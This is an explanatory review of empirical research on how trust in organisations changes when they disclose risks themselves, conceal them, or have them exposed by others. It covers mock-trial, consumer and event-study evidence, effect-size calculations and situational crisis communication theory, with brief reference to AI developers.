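# Trust after Concealed or Downplayed Risks Are Revealed: The Empirical Research and Its Bearing on AI Developers

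## What studies of concealment and trust compare

Crisis communication is the study of how organisations speak to the public about harm they have done or dangers they have found, and how people judge them afterwards. *Crisis Communication* (Diers-Lawson, 2017) dates the first research to 1953 and the field's rapid growth to the early 1990s. Management scholars, psychologists and financial economists study overlapping questions with their own methods. According to *Crises and Crisis Management* (Bundy, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2016), researchers from different disciplines often talk past one another.

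Most of these studies examine what an organisation should say once bad news is public. But *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) points out that companies tend to learn of a problem well before the public does, so their first decision is whether to disclose it or risk someone else discovering it. Developers of the most advanced AI systems face the same decision, since they can observe dangers in their models that outsiders have little means of checking.

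### Four outcomes

For one of their experiments, Fennis and Stroebe invented a drug company, AescuMed, whose cholesterol drug gives some users headaches. If only AescuMed knows about this risk, it can announce it at a press conference. Researchers call this self-disclosure, or stealing thunder, because the company reveals its own bad news before anyone else can. The company can also keep the risk secret (concealment). A regulator, journalist or leaker may then reveal it (third-party disclosure), or it may never be revealed.

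A company that conceals a risk may also make misleading statements about it. AescuMed could assure doctors that the drug has no side effects, or it could downplay the headaches by admitting to them but presenting them as rarer than its own data show. If the truth then comes out, the public learns about the headaches and that the company misled it. Such cases are not unusual, since Diers-Lawson's catalogue of tactics organisations can use includes minimisation, denial and reassurance.

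There are therefore four possible outcomes: the organisation discloses the risk first, others expose it after the organisation stayed silent, others expose it after the organisation actively reassured people, or it never comes out. An organisation can choose only the first outright. Whether staying quiet is the better choice depends on how likely exposure is and how much trust remains after each outcome. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) describes organisations that stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences of speaking. Fennis and Stroebe suspect that the decision depends mostly on how confident a company is that it can keep the secret, and they call such estimates notoriously unreliable.

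### The comparison that most experiments leave out

In the AescuMed experiment, 65 Dutch students read a newspaper article about the headaches. The article had two versions, which differed only in who revealed the headaches. In one, the company's board presented the finding at a press conference, and in the other, a national agency had discovered it.

Most experiments on self-disclosure compare confession with exposure by a third party. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, begin with the real dilemma of whether to confess or to keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. But all six of their experiments, with 1,573 participants in total, compare confession with exposure. *Should the shady steal thunder?* reports an experiment on 273 Dutch participants that makes the same comparison. Studies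 of this kind generally find that organisations which confess keep more trust than organisations which others expose. They cannot show that confessing is better than staying silent, because they include no organisation whose secret stayed hidden. Fennis and Stroebe suggested that future studies add a condition with no news at all.

A few studies do include a comparison with undiscovered silence. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave students one of three versions of a trial, in which the prosecutor raised a damaging fact about the defendant, the defence raised it first, or it never came up. The third version is a fair stand-in for undiscovered silence, since a juror who hears nothing cannot tell whether the defendant has a secret.

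Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, reviewed the courtroom and political studies then available and found that people were generally most persuasive when no damaging information came out, less persuasive when they revealed it themselves, and least persuasive when someone else did. An exception was an unpublished study in which participants considered a date with someone who had a curable sexually transmitted disease. The share who agreed was 70% when the person disclosed the disease, 60% when the subject never came up, and 50% when someone else revealed it.

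Kotowski then ran a test with 180 students and three scenarios. In one scenario, average credibility on a seven-point scale was highest when nothing was revealed (4.66), lower after each of four kinds of confession (3.78 to 4.06), and lowest after exposure (3.44). In the other two, neither confession nor exposure made a reliable difference. The test was weak because the 25-page questionnaire visibly tired participants.

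| Study | Organisation or person discloses first | Others reveal it | Others reveal it after reassurance | Nothing comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennis and Stroebe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Should the shady steal thunder?* | yes | yes | no | no |
| Williams and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kotowski | yes | yes | no | yes |

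Even the studies in the "others reveal it" column do not necessarily test concealment. The article about AescuMed did not state that the company had known about the headaches before the agency found them. Fennis and Stroebe argue that readers may infer a cover-up, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues concede that when a third party reveals wrongdoing, it remains unclear whether the wrongdoer hid the facts or was unaware of them. These experiments therefore probably understate the damage when the public learns for certain that an organisation knew.

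### Trust, credibility and reputation

Fennis and Stroebe use Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. A patient who takes AescuMed's pill trusts the company. Trustworthiness is the patient's underlying belief that the company is competent, well-meaning and honest.

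Most questionnaires measure the belief. Fennis and Stroebe asked students to rate their agreement with eight statements about a company from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers. Some statements were about honesty and others were about whether the firm regularly renewed its products, so the average could rise without anyone thinking the firm more honest. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018), in *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, avoided this problem by scoring competence, benevolence and integrity separately, with three statements for each.

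Credibility is a narrower concept that means how believable a source is. Since the 1950s, researchers have usually split it into expertise and trustworthiness; Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues add freedom from bias. They had participants rate a politician or doctor from 1 to 9 on words such as "sincere", "knowledgeable" and "believable". Participants do not always distinguish between these components. Kotowski wrote ten items for expertise and ten for trustworthiness, found that the two sets of answers were very strongly correlated, and merged them. People can also find a company credible without trusting it. For example, they may fully believe its account of its faulty brakes and refuse to buy the car.

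Reputation is an organisation's standing with an audience, built on its past conduct. Bundy and colleagues class it with trust and legitimacy as a "social evaluation" and cite work showing that the same response to a crisis can succeed with investors and fail with the general public. An organisation therefore has several reputations, and which one a study captures depends on the measure it uses.

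Ratings are only one such measure. *Should the shady steal thunder?* also measures purchase intention, and *How to tell the crisis* measures intention to invest. Stating an intention doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Fennis and Stroebe came a little closer to measuring behaviour by offering students a coupon for a free health-check CD-ROM from AescuMed and counting who filled it in. Sales figures record what customers actually buy, but people also buy from firms they distrust when the alternatives are worse or more expensive. Share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so a fall after a scandal reflects expected fines and repair bills as well as lost sales. Opinion polls cover the wider public but are seldom taken just before and just after a revelation, when researchers would want them.

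### Three research designs

A vignette experiment gives people a short scenario, varies a detail at random and asks for ratings. In the main experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. Some learned of it from an oversight committee, the rest from the politician. Because the versions were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute a reliable difference in ratings to the version. The setup is artificial, since participants have nothing at stake, read one text once and aren't asked again a year later. The researcher also decides whether the secret comes out, so the design can't be used to estimate how often real secrets do. Still, this design could supply the missing comparison more easily than any other, by leaving the bad news out of one version.

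An event study works with share prices. The researcher first estimates, from a quiet period before the news, how a share usually moves with the market, and uses that to predict its return on the day the news breaks. The gap between the two is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β its usual sensitivity to the market. If a share with no drift normally moves one for one with the market, but falls 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −5%. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over a few days around the news.

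An event study assumes that nothing else moved the share price. Companies can deliberately violate this assumption. Kellogg Insight's *Softening the Blow of Bad News* (2007) describes research by Benjamin Lansford on firms that timed announcements of new patents to offset disappointing earnings. The predicted share price is that of a firm whose news did not break, so an event study of a scandal compares exposure with continued silence, a comparison most vignettes omit. It does not show what would have happened if the same firm had disclosed first. Comparing firms that confessed with firms that others exposed does not solve this, because firms choose whether to confess and may do so when the news is mild or about to leak anyway. Event studies also leave out firms that were never caught, since they have no event to study.

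The remaining design follows affected and unaffected groups over time and subtracts the unaffected group's change from the affected group's. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues knew in advance that the Dutch financial markets regulator would announce one of its own errors on 29 June 2016. They surveyed members of the regulator's consumer panel five days before the announcement and 564 of the same people two days after it. Before answering the second survey, participants were randomly assigned to read the regulator's press release, one of three news articles or nothing. On a five-point scale, ratings of the regulator's competence fell by 0.26 among those who read the press release, about 0.5 among those who read an article and 0.22 among those who read nothing. Subtracting the fall among those who read nothing leaves 0.03 for the press release and between 0.25 and 0.30 for the articles.

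Trust fell even in the control group because more than half of its members, 60 of 113, had already come across the story in the ordinary news. Comparison with this group may therefore understate the harm done by the press release. Trust in the regulator's competence was lower after every version of the news, including the regulator's own, than in the first survey, which was taken when the regulator knew of its error but the panel did not. The press release also apologised and promised improvement, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the apology and promise from the benefit of disclosing the error first. The panel was 81% male with an average age of 61, and one of the three researchers worked for the regulator.

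Comparisons between firms have the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher might compare a carmaker's sales before and after a scandal with its rivals' sales over the same period. Bundy and colleagues cite studies in which chemical spills at one firm worsened views of others in the industry, and in which toy makers that were not at fault got worse press after competitors' recalls. The comparison understates the damage if such spillover also lowers the rivals' sales, and overstates it if the rivals gain the customers who leave.

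### How to read a correlation

Many of these papers report results as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. At zero, knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other. Suppose 100 people read that a company disclosed a fault and another 100 read that a journalist exposed it. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second say they trust the company, the correlation between disclosure and trust is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. This subtraction is exact when the groups are equal in size and half of all participants express trust. A correlation of 0.20 leaves many exceptions, since 40 people still distrust the company after reading that it disclosed the fault and 40 still trust it after reading that a journalist exposed it.

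Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that confession had an advantage over exposure in trustworthiness, with r = 0.13 across their six experiments. On that scale, the difference is like 56.5 readers in a hundred being trusting after a confession, compared with 43.5 after exposure. Some papers instead give Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. With equal groups, an r of 0.20 corresponds to a d of about 0.4.

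A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce it, and in a large enough sample even a tiny effect can be significant. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found that a wrongdoer who explained the reasons for confessing gained credibility over one who merely confessed. The result was significant, but the effect was only r = 0.04, or 52 against 48. Small samples give less precise estimates. The coupon test with 65 students implies a correlation of just under 0.5, but the plausible range runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.65.

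In Fennis and Stroebe's third experiment, students' ratings of a company's trustworthiness correlated at 0.51 with how favourably they thought of it overall. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two ratings had in common, about 26%. Each student read a randomly assigned article, but trust in the company was not randomly assigned, so the correlation alone does not show whether trust raised the students' opinion of the company or a good opinion raised their trust.

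## Experiments on disclosing bad news before others do

Psychologists first tested self-disclosure on mock juries. A lawyer who knows of damaging evidence can usually expect the other side to raise it, so the choice is between disclosing it first and letting the opponent do so. Researchers who later studied companies mostly kept this comparison, although a company may also be able to keep the bad news secret.

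### Mock trials

Williams and colleagues ran two mock trials in which one side disclosed evidence damaging to its own case, its opponent revealed the evidence, or neither side mentioned it. In the first, 257 students from introductory psychology classes at two large universities in the American Midwest read or heard an assault case. The evidence harmed the defendant's case significantly less when the defence raised it first, even though the prosecutor then repeated it.

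In the second experiment, 148 students heard a civil negligence trial in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness. This time the witness himself disclosed it, and again the evidence did less harm than when the opposing lawyer raised it.

Disclosure reduced the damage but did not remove it. In the courtroom and political studies that Kotowski reviewed, people still did best when the damaging evidence never came up. Kotowski also describes an unpublished 1995 study by Ondrus and Williams that found the most complete recovery. Voters in that study were almost as willing to vote for a candidate who admitted taking part in a scandal as they were when there was no scandal.

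It is hard to say where disclosure helps most. Kotowski points out that the effect looked largest in the dating study, smaller in the political study and smallest in the court study, but that each measured something different. Researchers counted agreements to a date in the dating study, collected ratings of persuasiveness in the political study and asked for a verdict of guilty or not guilty in the court study. A juror who goes from sure to fairly sure of a defendant's guilt may still vote to convict, so verdicts can fail to show a change that would appear on a rating scale.

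In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams found that disclosing the evidence helped the defence even when its lawyer did not play it down, and whether or not the opponent also mentioned it. Disclosure stopped helping when the opponent told jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports a similar limit for messages from organisations.

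### Journalists and consumers

The public usually learns of a company's bad news from reporters, so reporters' opinion of the company matters. *Stormy weather* (Arpan and Pompper, 2003) tested self-disclosure on journalists at two seminars of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, and on journalists and journalism students at a regional conference. Participants read about a chemical spill at a factory, where a pipe had burst near a broken window and the chemical had spurted onto pavement that drained into a river.

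Both versions described the same danger. In each, an official from the state's environmental agency warned that the chemical could make people seriously ill and might kill thousands of fish. In one version he spoke at a press conference where the company broke the news, and in the other he was already at the river.

*The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012) found that the journalists rated the company as more credible when it broke the news itself. A higher credibility rating does not guarantee gentler coverage, because a press conference also gives reporters a story they might have missed.

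According to Claeys's summary, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered a company more credible when it disclosed its own crisis, and also judged the crisis to be less serious. The second effect seemed to follow from the first, since people who believed the company more worried less about the crisis. This helps the company but could harm people who ought to take precautions.

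Most of this research uses invented companies, so participants have no earlier opinion of them. Alriyami (2020), in *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up*, used four real companies: the chemical maker Dow, the car brand Cadillac, the food company Nestlé and Southwest Airlines. He invented a crisis for each and presented it in a tweet to 940 American Twitter users, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The tweet came from either the company or the *New York Times*, and appeared to have reached either many people or few.

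Participants who saw the company's own tweet found the company more credible, were more satisfied with it and were more willing to buy from it. Satisfaction was higher still when the tweet seemed to have reached many people. The comparison also reflects participants' opinions of the *New York Times*, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with disclosure. Their earlier opinions of the companies may matter too, which is why *Should the shady steal thunder?* varied a company's prior reputation.

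These ratings don't measure how disclosure may hurt a company in other ways, and a company that gains credibility by disclosing could still lose money. Alriyami lists three reasons why companies hesitate to disclose: an early statement may expose them to lawsuits, they may not have had time to establish the facts, and they may want to agree on a single message first.

### Disclosure with and without an apology

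Fear of lawsuits is also why company lawyers often advise against apologising. Claeys and Veroline Cauberghe therefore asked whether a company that discloses first still needs to apologise. They invented a computer hardware company that had committed fraud, and sent an online questionnaire to a convenience sample of 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians aged 19 to 86. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud. In both cases, the company then gave the facts either with or without an apology.

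Participants rated the company's credibility on a seven-point scale. When the prosecutor revealed the fraud and the company gave only the facts, the average rating was 2.58. When the company revealed the fraud itself and gave only the facts, the average was 3.29. When the company apologized, the average was 3.41 regardless of who revealed the fraud.

The data are not strong enough to support Claeys's conclusion that a company which discloses first does not need to apologise, or the inference from the same figures that an exposed company can make up for not disclosing first by apologising. Among the 73 people who read that the company had disclosed the fraud, an apology added 0.12 points. By a rough calculation of the margin of error, the true gain could be as much as 0.6 points, nearly as large as the benefit of disclosure itself.

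There is also only weak evidence that an apology matters more when others reveal the bad news than when the organization discloses it first. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong in 5.6% of such experiments, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. For reputation, which Claeys and Cauberghe measured with twenty further questions, the figure was 8.5%.

Every average credibility rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4, even when the company had both disclosed the fraud and apologised. Participants who read about the disclosure never saw the prosecutor respond, though in reality an investigation would probably follow. Claeys cites earlier work suggesting that disclosure works best when an outside attack follows it.

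### The best recent estimate

Researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect, so the average effect in published experiments is usually too high. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues avoided this problem within their own work by pooling all six of their experiments on the question, including those they would otherwise not have published.

In the main experiment, the politician who had accepted the prohibited donation was known for opposing corruption, and every version mentioned that he had returned the money. Participants rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 on the nine-point scale when the oversight committee revealed the donation and at 4.75 when he revealed it himself. They rated his expertise at 4.66 and 5.40, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant. His credibility, measured with only two of the ten ratings, was 4.34 when the committee revealed the donation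 and 4.90 when he did, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Other participants read a confession with an explanation. When the politician said he was coming forward because he did not want to break the public's trust and because dishonesty is unjust, participants rated his trustworthiness 5.63. When he instead described the extensive investigation through which his team had found the donation, the rating was 5.73. Each explanation therefore added about as much trust as the confession itself had. Giving both explanations did not increase trust further (5.58).

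An organisation could offer such explanations before it has established all the facts about the harm. But the explanations in the experiment were flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues concede that the true reason for confessing can also reflect badly on the person, for instance if they confessed because an employee had threatened to go public.

The other five experiments were similar. Three were about the politician and two were about a doctor whose neglect had led to complications for a patient. One sample was Spanish and the rest were Canadian. The table gives the main results for all six experiments. The t value is the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, so a larger t means stronger evidence of a difference. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

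| Comparison | Rating | t | r as published | r between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confession against exposure | trustworthiness | 6.97 | 0.13 | about 0.25 |
| Plain confession against exposure | credibility | 4.87 | 0.09 | about 0.18 |
| Plain confession against exposure | expertise | 4.32 | 0.08 | about 0.16 |
| Confession with reasons against plain confession | trustworthiness | 3.61 | 0.13 | about 0.13 |
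| Confession with reasons against plain confession | credibility | 2.12 | 0.04 | about 0.08 |
| Confession with account of the discovery against plain confession | trustworthiness | 3.60 | 0.13 | about 0.13 |
| Confession with account of the discovery against plain confession | credibility | 2.38 | 0.04 | about 0.09 |

The advantage in credibility was uncertain in the main experiment but became clear with more participants. The explanations still increased trustworthiness and credibility, but no longer significantly affected expertise.

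Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report r = 0.13 for both a t of 6.97 and a t of 3.61. The second 0.13 is probably a copying error, because in samples of similar size, a t half as large should come with an r about half as large. In the other rows of the table, t is between 53 and 60 times r. The first 0.13 fits that pattern, but the correlations for the two explanations should be about 0.07.

The published figures also understate the difference between confession and exposure. The usual formula for turning a t value into a correlation is

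r = t / √(t² + df)

where df, the degrees of freedom, is slightly less than the number of participants. With all 1,573 participants, a t of 6.97 gives an r of about 0.17. But more than half of those participants read a version with an explanation. If the groups within each experiment were about equal in size, only around 730 people read either the plain confession or the exposure, and counting only them gives an r of about 0.25. In a hundred readers of each version, that is like 62.5 trusting the wrongdoer after a confession and 37.5 after exposure, a wider gap than the published 0.13 implies. It corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.5, and the main experiment's averages give nearly the same value.

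Even this may be slightly low, because some participants did not notice who had revealed the news. When asked on a nine-point scale whether the politician had publicly admitted his behaviour, those who read the plain confession averaged only 6.00, and those who read the committee's announcement averaged 4.28. Claeys and Cauberghe had the same problem. Only 77% of their participants in the disclosure versions recognised that the company had revealed the fraud itself.

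The benefit of confessing did not detectably depend on whether the wrongdoer was a politician or a doctor, or on whether he had made amends. However, all the participants were undergraduates, and every wrongdoer was an individual.

### How the estimate compares with other studies

There seems to be no meta-analysis of self-disclosure, which would give a firmer answer by statistically combining the results of many research teams. *Reflections on a meta-analysis* discusses one on situational crisis communication theory, Timothy Coombs's theory that an organisation should match its response to how much people blame it. Alriyami notes that the theory does not cover stealing thunder.

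Estimates for companies vary widely. The AescuMed coupon test implied a correlation of just under 0.5. In the Belgian experiment, the averages imply a correlation between disclosure and credibility of about 0.35 when the company gave only the facts, and zero when it apologised. Both experiments were small, so the pooled figure of about 0.25 is a more reliable estimate of the effect on trust, even though it comes from a single research team and stories about individuals.

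## Why self-disclosure helps and when it stops helping

Disclosing bad news first does less damage than having someone else expose it, though Claeys lists several reasons to expect the opposite. An early confession makes a bad first impression, which can colour everything the audience hears later. It also removes any doubt about whether the accusation is true. If a critic then repeats the news, the public hears it twice and remembers it better. Researchers have several explanations for why confession is still less damaging, and these imply different limits on when it helps. For example, if confession works by showing honesty, it should fail when the audience sees a selfish motive.

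### A sign of honesty

People expect an organisation to say what suits it, so they have less reason to suspect bias when it says something against its own interests. Kotowski describes a 1978 experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken told participants about a speaker's background and audience before they read the speech. Participants found a speaker who went against the bias they expected more honest, sincere and persuasive than one who confirmed it. Kotowski also retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's story of a waiter who steered customers from a poor dish to a slightly cheaper one. The customers concluded that he was on their side, ordered more and left bigger tips.

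If confession works this way, it should raise credibility, and credibility should then improve the audience's overall verdict. Researchers test for such a chain by splitting the effect of disclosure into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of disclosure on credibility × effect of credibility on the verdict)

They estimate the direct effect by comparing people who gave similar credibility ratings. If disclosure makes no difference among those people, credibility may explain the whole effect. Claeys and Cauberghe found this pattern in their experiment on the hardware company's fraud. Williams and colleagues also found that credibility explained the effect in both of their mock trials. But when Dolnik, Case and Williams repeated the test in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, controlling for credibility did not reliably shrink the effect.

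Kotowski suspects that the two teams measured different things. Williams and colleagues combined single questions about trustworthiness, preparedness and convincingness into one scale, and neither team reported how reliable its scale was. Kotowski adds that disclosure may work in several ways at once. That would explain why part of the effect remained, but not why controlling for credibility made no reliable difference.

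The test also relies on a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign how credible each reader finds the company. The published statistics from the Belgian fraud experiment imply a correlation of about 0.70 between credibility and reputation among people who read the same version. This may be because people who like a company rate it well on every question.

Credibility may also matter more to some audiences than to others. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* reports an experiment that varied how closely mock jurors could think about a case. Disclosure reduced guilty verdicts only among those who could not think about it closely, and who seemed to rely on the source's credibility instead. An organisation may therefore gain less from disclosure to regulators and specialists, who have the time and knowledge to judge the facts.

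### A less serious view of the facts

Jurors who hear a defendant volunteer something damaging may assume that it cannot be so bad if the defendant chose to reveal it. Dolnik and colleagues found that mock jurors did interpret the evidence as less damaging when the defence had raised it first. Arpan and Pompper looked for the same reaction among the journalists who read about the chemical spill and did not find it, but the official's warning in that story was hard to interpret more mildly.

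An organisation that discloses a problem first can also play it down, which Williams and colleagues suggested is part of why disclosure works. When a blackmailer threatened the American talk-show host David Letterman over his affairs with employees, Letterman told the story on his show as a funny anecdote. Claeys credits this with limiting the damage.

The mock trial by Dolnik and colleagues suggests that such downplaying is unnecessary. Claeys objects that a lawyer who minimises the evidence changes the content of the message, whereas framing, strictly speaking, means presenting the same content differently. *Implications of stealing thunder* reports a test of such framing with 168 participants. A company that expressed sadness about its crisis kept a better reputation than one that used a rational tone, but only if it had disclosed the crisis itself. Tone can therefore add to the benefit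 of disclosure, but these experiments give an organisation no reason to play down the danger.

### Old news

Commodity theory, which Brock proposed in 1968, offers another explanation, one that doesn't depend on the speaker's character. It holds that people value things more when they are hard to get. Applied to information, it implies that a fact seems less important and attracts less interest when an organisation volunteers it than when the organisation has kept it secret.

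Claeys tested this by using an eye tracker to record where 66 students looked on a screen as they read newspaper articles. Some were about an invented soap company that had cut safety checks to save money and burned customers with wrongly mixed chemicals in its soap. One group read an article in which the company disclosed this, while the other read an unrelated article. Both groups later saw a page with three articles, including a consumer organisation's attack on the company, and chose one to read in full.

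Students who had read the disclosure looked at the main text of the attack for an average of 8 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for students who had not. Among students who had not read the disclosure, those who spent longer on the attack thought much worse of the company (r = −0.62). Among those who had read it, there was no such relationship (r = 0.02).

These results fit commodity theory but also have a simpler explanation. Students who had read the disclosure already knew the story, so they learned little from the attack and may already have formed an opinion of the company. Claeys compared the correlations rather than the average reputation ratings, so the experiment does not show that disclosure left the company with a better reputation.

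A second experiment, on 86 students, gave weaker support. Claeys used a fictional company whose vegetables carried a dangerous bacterium. The table shows how long students looked at the attack and how strongly that time correlated with their opinion of the company.

| Who had fallen ill | Company disclosed first | Reading time | Correlation with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the participants' own city | yes | 13 seconds | −0.14 |
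| Students in the participants' own city | no | 25 seconds | −0.53 |
| Elderly people in the Netherlands | yes | 17 seconds | −0.22 |
| Elderly people in the Netherlands | no | 13 seconds | −0.42 |

Disclosure reduced reading time only when the outbreak threatened people like the participants. The correlations were weaker after disclosure in both cases, but by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in seven. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) nevertheless presents the two experiments as evidence that disclosure reduces both the attention later criticism gets and the harm it does.

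If secrecy makes information seem important, a vague confession should help little, because the details remain secret. Before he became president, for example, George W. Bush admitted to past drinking problems but not to his arrest for drunk driving, and Bill Clinton admitted to causing pain in his marriage without mentioning particular affairs. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen et al., 2021) compared confessions at different levels of detail in four studies. Only the most detailed confessions worked well, and the studies found no evidence that general or moderately specific ones protected people's overall opinion of the wrongdoer.

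This also fits the honesty explanation, since a vague confession carries little risk for the speaker and can look evasive. But it counts against the idea that admitting fault is enough. It is less clear how much detail an organisation needs to give. The politician in the main experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues gave only moderately specific information about the donation and still gained trust.

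### When the audience sees a tactic

In the 2003 mock trial, disclosure stopped helping the defence once the opposing lawyer told jurors that it was a tactic. Commodity theory cannot easily explain this, because the lawyer's remark did not make the evidence any more secret. The honesty explanation predicts the result, because the remark gave jurors a reason to doubt the defence's motive. The reinterpretation explanation also predicts it, because jurors who know about the tactic can understand why the defence raised the evidence without concluding that the evidence is harmless.

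*Weathering the crisis* reports the same limit for companies. Disclosure made no difference once readers were explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Readers who felt attached to the brand responded more favourably to the disclosure than other readers. A company's critics are unlikely to feel that attachment, and are the most likely to tell others that the disclosure is meant to persuade.

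Kotowski's experiment gives some reason to doubt that speakers lose much credibility when readers recognize a confession as a tactic. It compared four kinds of confession, which differed in whether readers were aware of the tactic and whether the speaker rebutted the damaging information. In the one scenario with clear results, all four earned similar credibility ratings. This suggests that awareness did not reduce the speaker's credibility much there, although the test was weak.

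Some people see self-disclosure as a tactic without anyone telling them it is one. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected answers from 286 Koreans about companies that disclose their own crises. Some respondents distrusted all corporations so strongly that they dismissed disclosure as another selfish and irresponsible strategy.

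Kim and Lee then ran an experiment on 426 Koreans, varying who revealed the crisis, whether the company communicated transparently, and whether its follow-up actions were good or poor. Despite any cynicism, disclosure on average still led participants to judge the company as more ethical and made them more willing to speak well of it. But its effect on credibility and on willingness to recommend the company depended on the follow-up, and Kim and Lee conclude that companies need to back disclosure with action.

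Zhou and Shin concluded in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* that disclosure may not work the same way everywhere. They paired real crises that organisations had disclosed with crises that others had exposed, in Western and non-Western cultures. With only six pairs, however, they could not separate the influence of culture from other differences between the crises.

### Product failures, moral wrongs and crimes

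Confessing might help a company more after immoral conduct than after the sale of a faulty product. Immoral conduct makes people doubt the company's integrity, and candour is evidence of integrity. After a faulty product, they may doubt its competence instead, and candour does little to show that its next product will be safe.

*An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) found that, among 180 Dutch participants, disclosure protected trust in the brand and attitudes towards it after a moral harm but had no advantage over exposure after a product harm. Yet *Should the shady steal thunder?*, a 2018 paper with two of the same authors, reports that disclosure worked better than exposure after a product harm.

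*Crisis on board*, a master's thesis (Hulzink, 2015), seems to describe Hegner and colleagues' experiment, but with 186 participants and less certain results. The difference between crisis types was only marginally significant. Disclosure had a clear overall effect only on purchase intention, whereas the published article also reports overall effects on trust and attitude.

These samples are too small to settle the question. With about 45 people in each of four groups, the margin of error for the difference between crisis types is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole benefit of disclosure (about 0.5) in the pooled estimate from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. They also found no sign, in a much larger sample, that the benefit differed between the politician's prohibited donation and the doctor's neglect. The conflicting Dutch results may therefore be due to chance,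 and companies should not rely on either.

Governments encourage companies to report their own violations of the law, despite the legal risk to the companies. *How to tell the crisis* found that the effect of such a disclosure depended on the company's record of social responsibility. Disclosure and record together influenced how severe people thought the violation was, which influenced how angry they were. Their anger then affected their attitude to the company, their view of its ethics and their willingness to invest in it.

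This chain resembles the reinterpretation in the mock trials, except that here the company's past conduct influenced how people interpreted the disclosure. It warrants the same caution as the tests of credibility.

### What earns credit

An audience cannot observe an organisation's motive for disclosing, so it has to infer the motive, partly from how much the disclosure harms the organisation. A detailed confession is harder to dismiss as public relations because it gives critics material and may lead them to further faults. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues in which confessors seemed more credible when they had been unlikely to be found out.

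However, people sometimes get credit for disclosing a problem even when exposure is imminent. In 2016 the tennis player Maria Sharapova announced her failed drug test before the tennis authorities did, and said repeatedly that she felt morally obliged to tell the public. Several sponsors left her, but Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that she received widespread support, and they suggest that her explanation helped.

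Their experiments partly support that reading. In the pooled data, wrongdoers who explained both why they were confessing and how they had found the fault earned slightly less trust than those who explained only one (r = −0.05). Too much flattering explanation might look like a tactic, but the difference was tiny and only two of the six experiments tested the combination.

Later evidence can also change how people read a confession. *How downplaying or exaggerating crime severity in a confession affects perceived guilt* reports an experiment in which participants compared a suspect's confession with a police report. Participants were less certain of the suspect's guilt when the confession downplayed or exaggerated the crime, but downplaying it also had a separate effect that increased perceived guilt. An organisation that discloses only the milder part of what it knows may face a similar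 reaction when a regulator or leaker supplies the rest.

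## How blame, past crises and prior reputation shape the damage

People who learn that an organisation held back part of the truth may also blame it more for the harm. Situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) bases its advice on this blame, which Coombs calls crisis responsibility. The theory draws on attribution theory in psychology, which holds that people look for the causes of events, especially bad and unexpected ones. They tend to feel angry at someone who could have prevented the harm and sympathetic towards someone who could not. SCCT predicts that the more people blame an organisation for a crisis, the worse they will think of it and the less willing they will be to buy from it or support it.

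### From the type of crisis to the response

SCCT sets out a sequence of decisions for managers, all of which come after people's safety. Before the organisation addresses its reputation, it should tell people how to protect themselves, explain what happened, express sympathy and describe how it will prevent a repeat.

Managers first classify the crisis by how much blame people are likely to assign. *Measuring a World in Crisis* (Page, 2018) traces the classification to a 2002 study of 130 students, in which Coombs and Holladay sorted 13 kinds of crisis into three groups. In the victim group, the organisation suffers from something outside its control, such as an earthquake or a false rumour. The accidental group covers equipment failures and technical faults in products. The intentional group covers both misconduct and accidents caused by human error, so Coombs's other name for it, "preventable",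 is more accurate.

Managers then adjust for the organisation's record. If the organisation has had similar crises before, or has a history of treating people badly, they should expect a victim crisis to do as much damage as an accidental one, and an accidental crisis to do as much as an intentional one. The theory includes no matching reduction for a good record.

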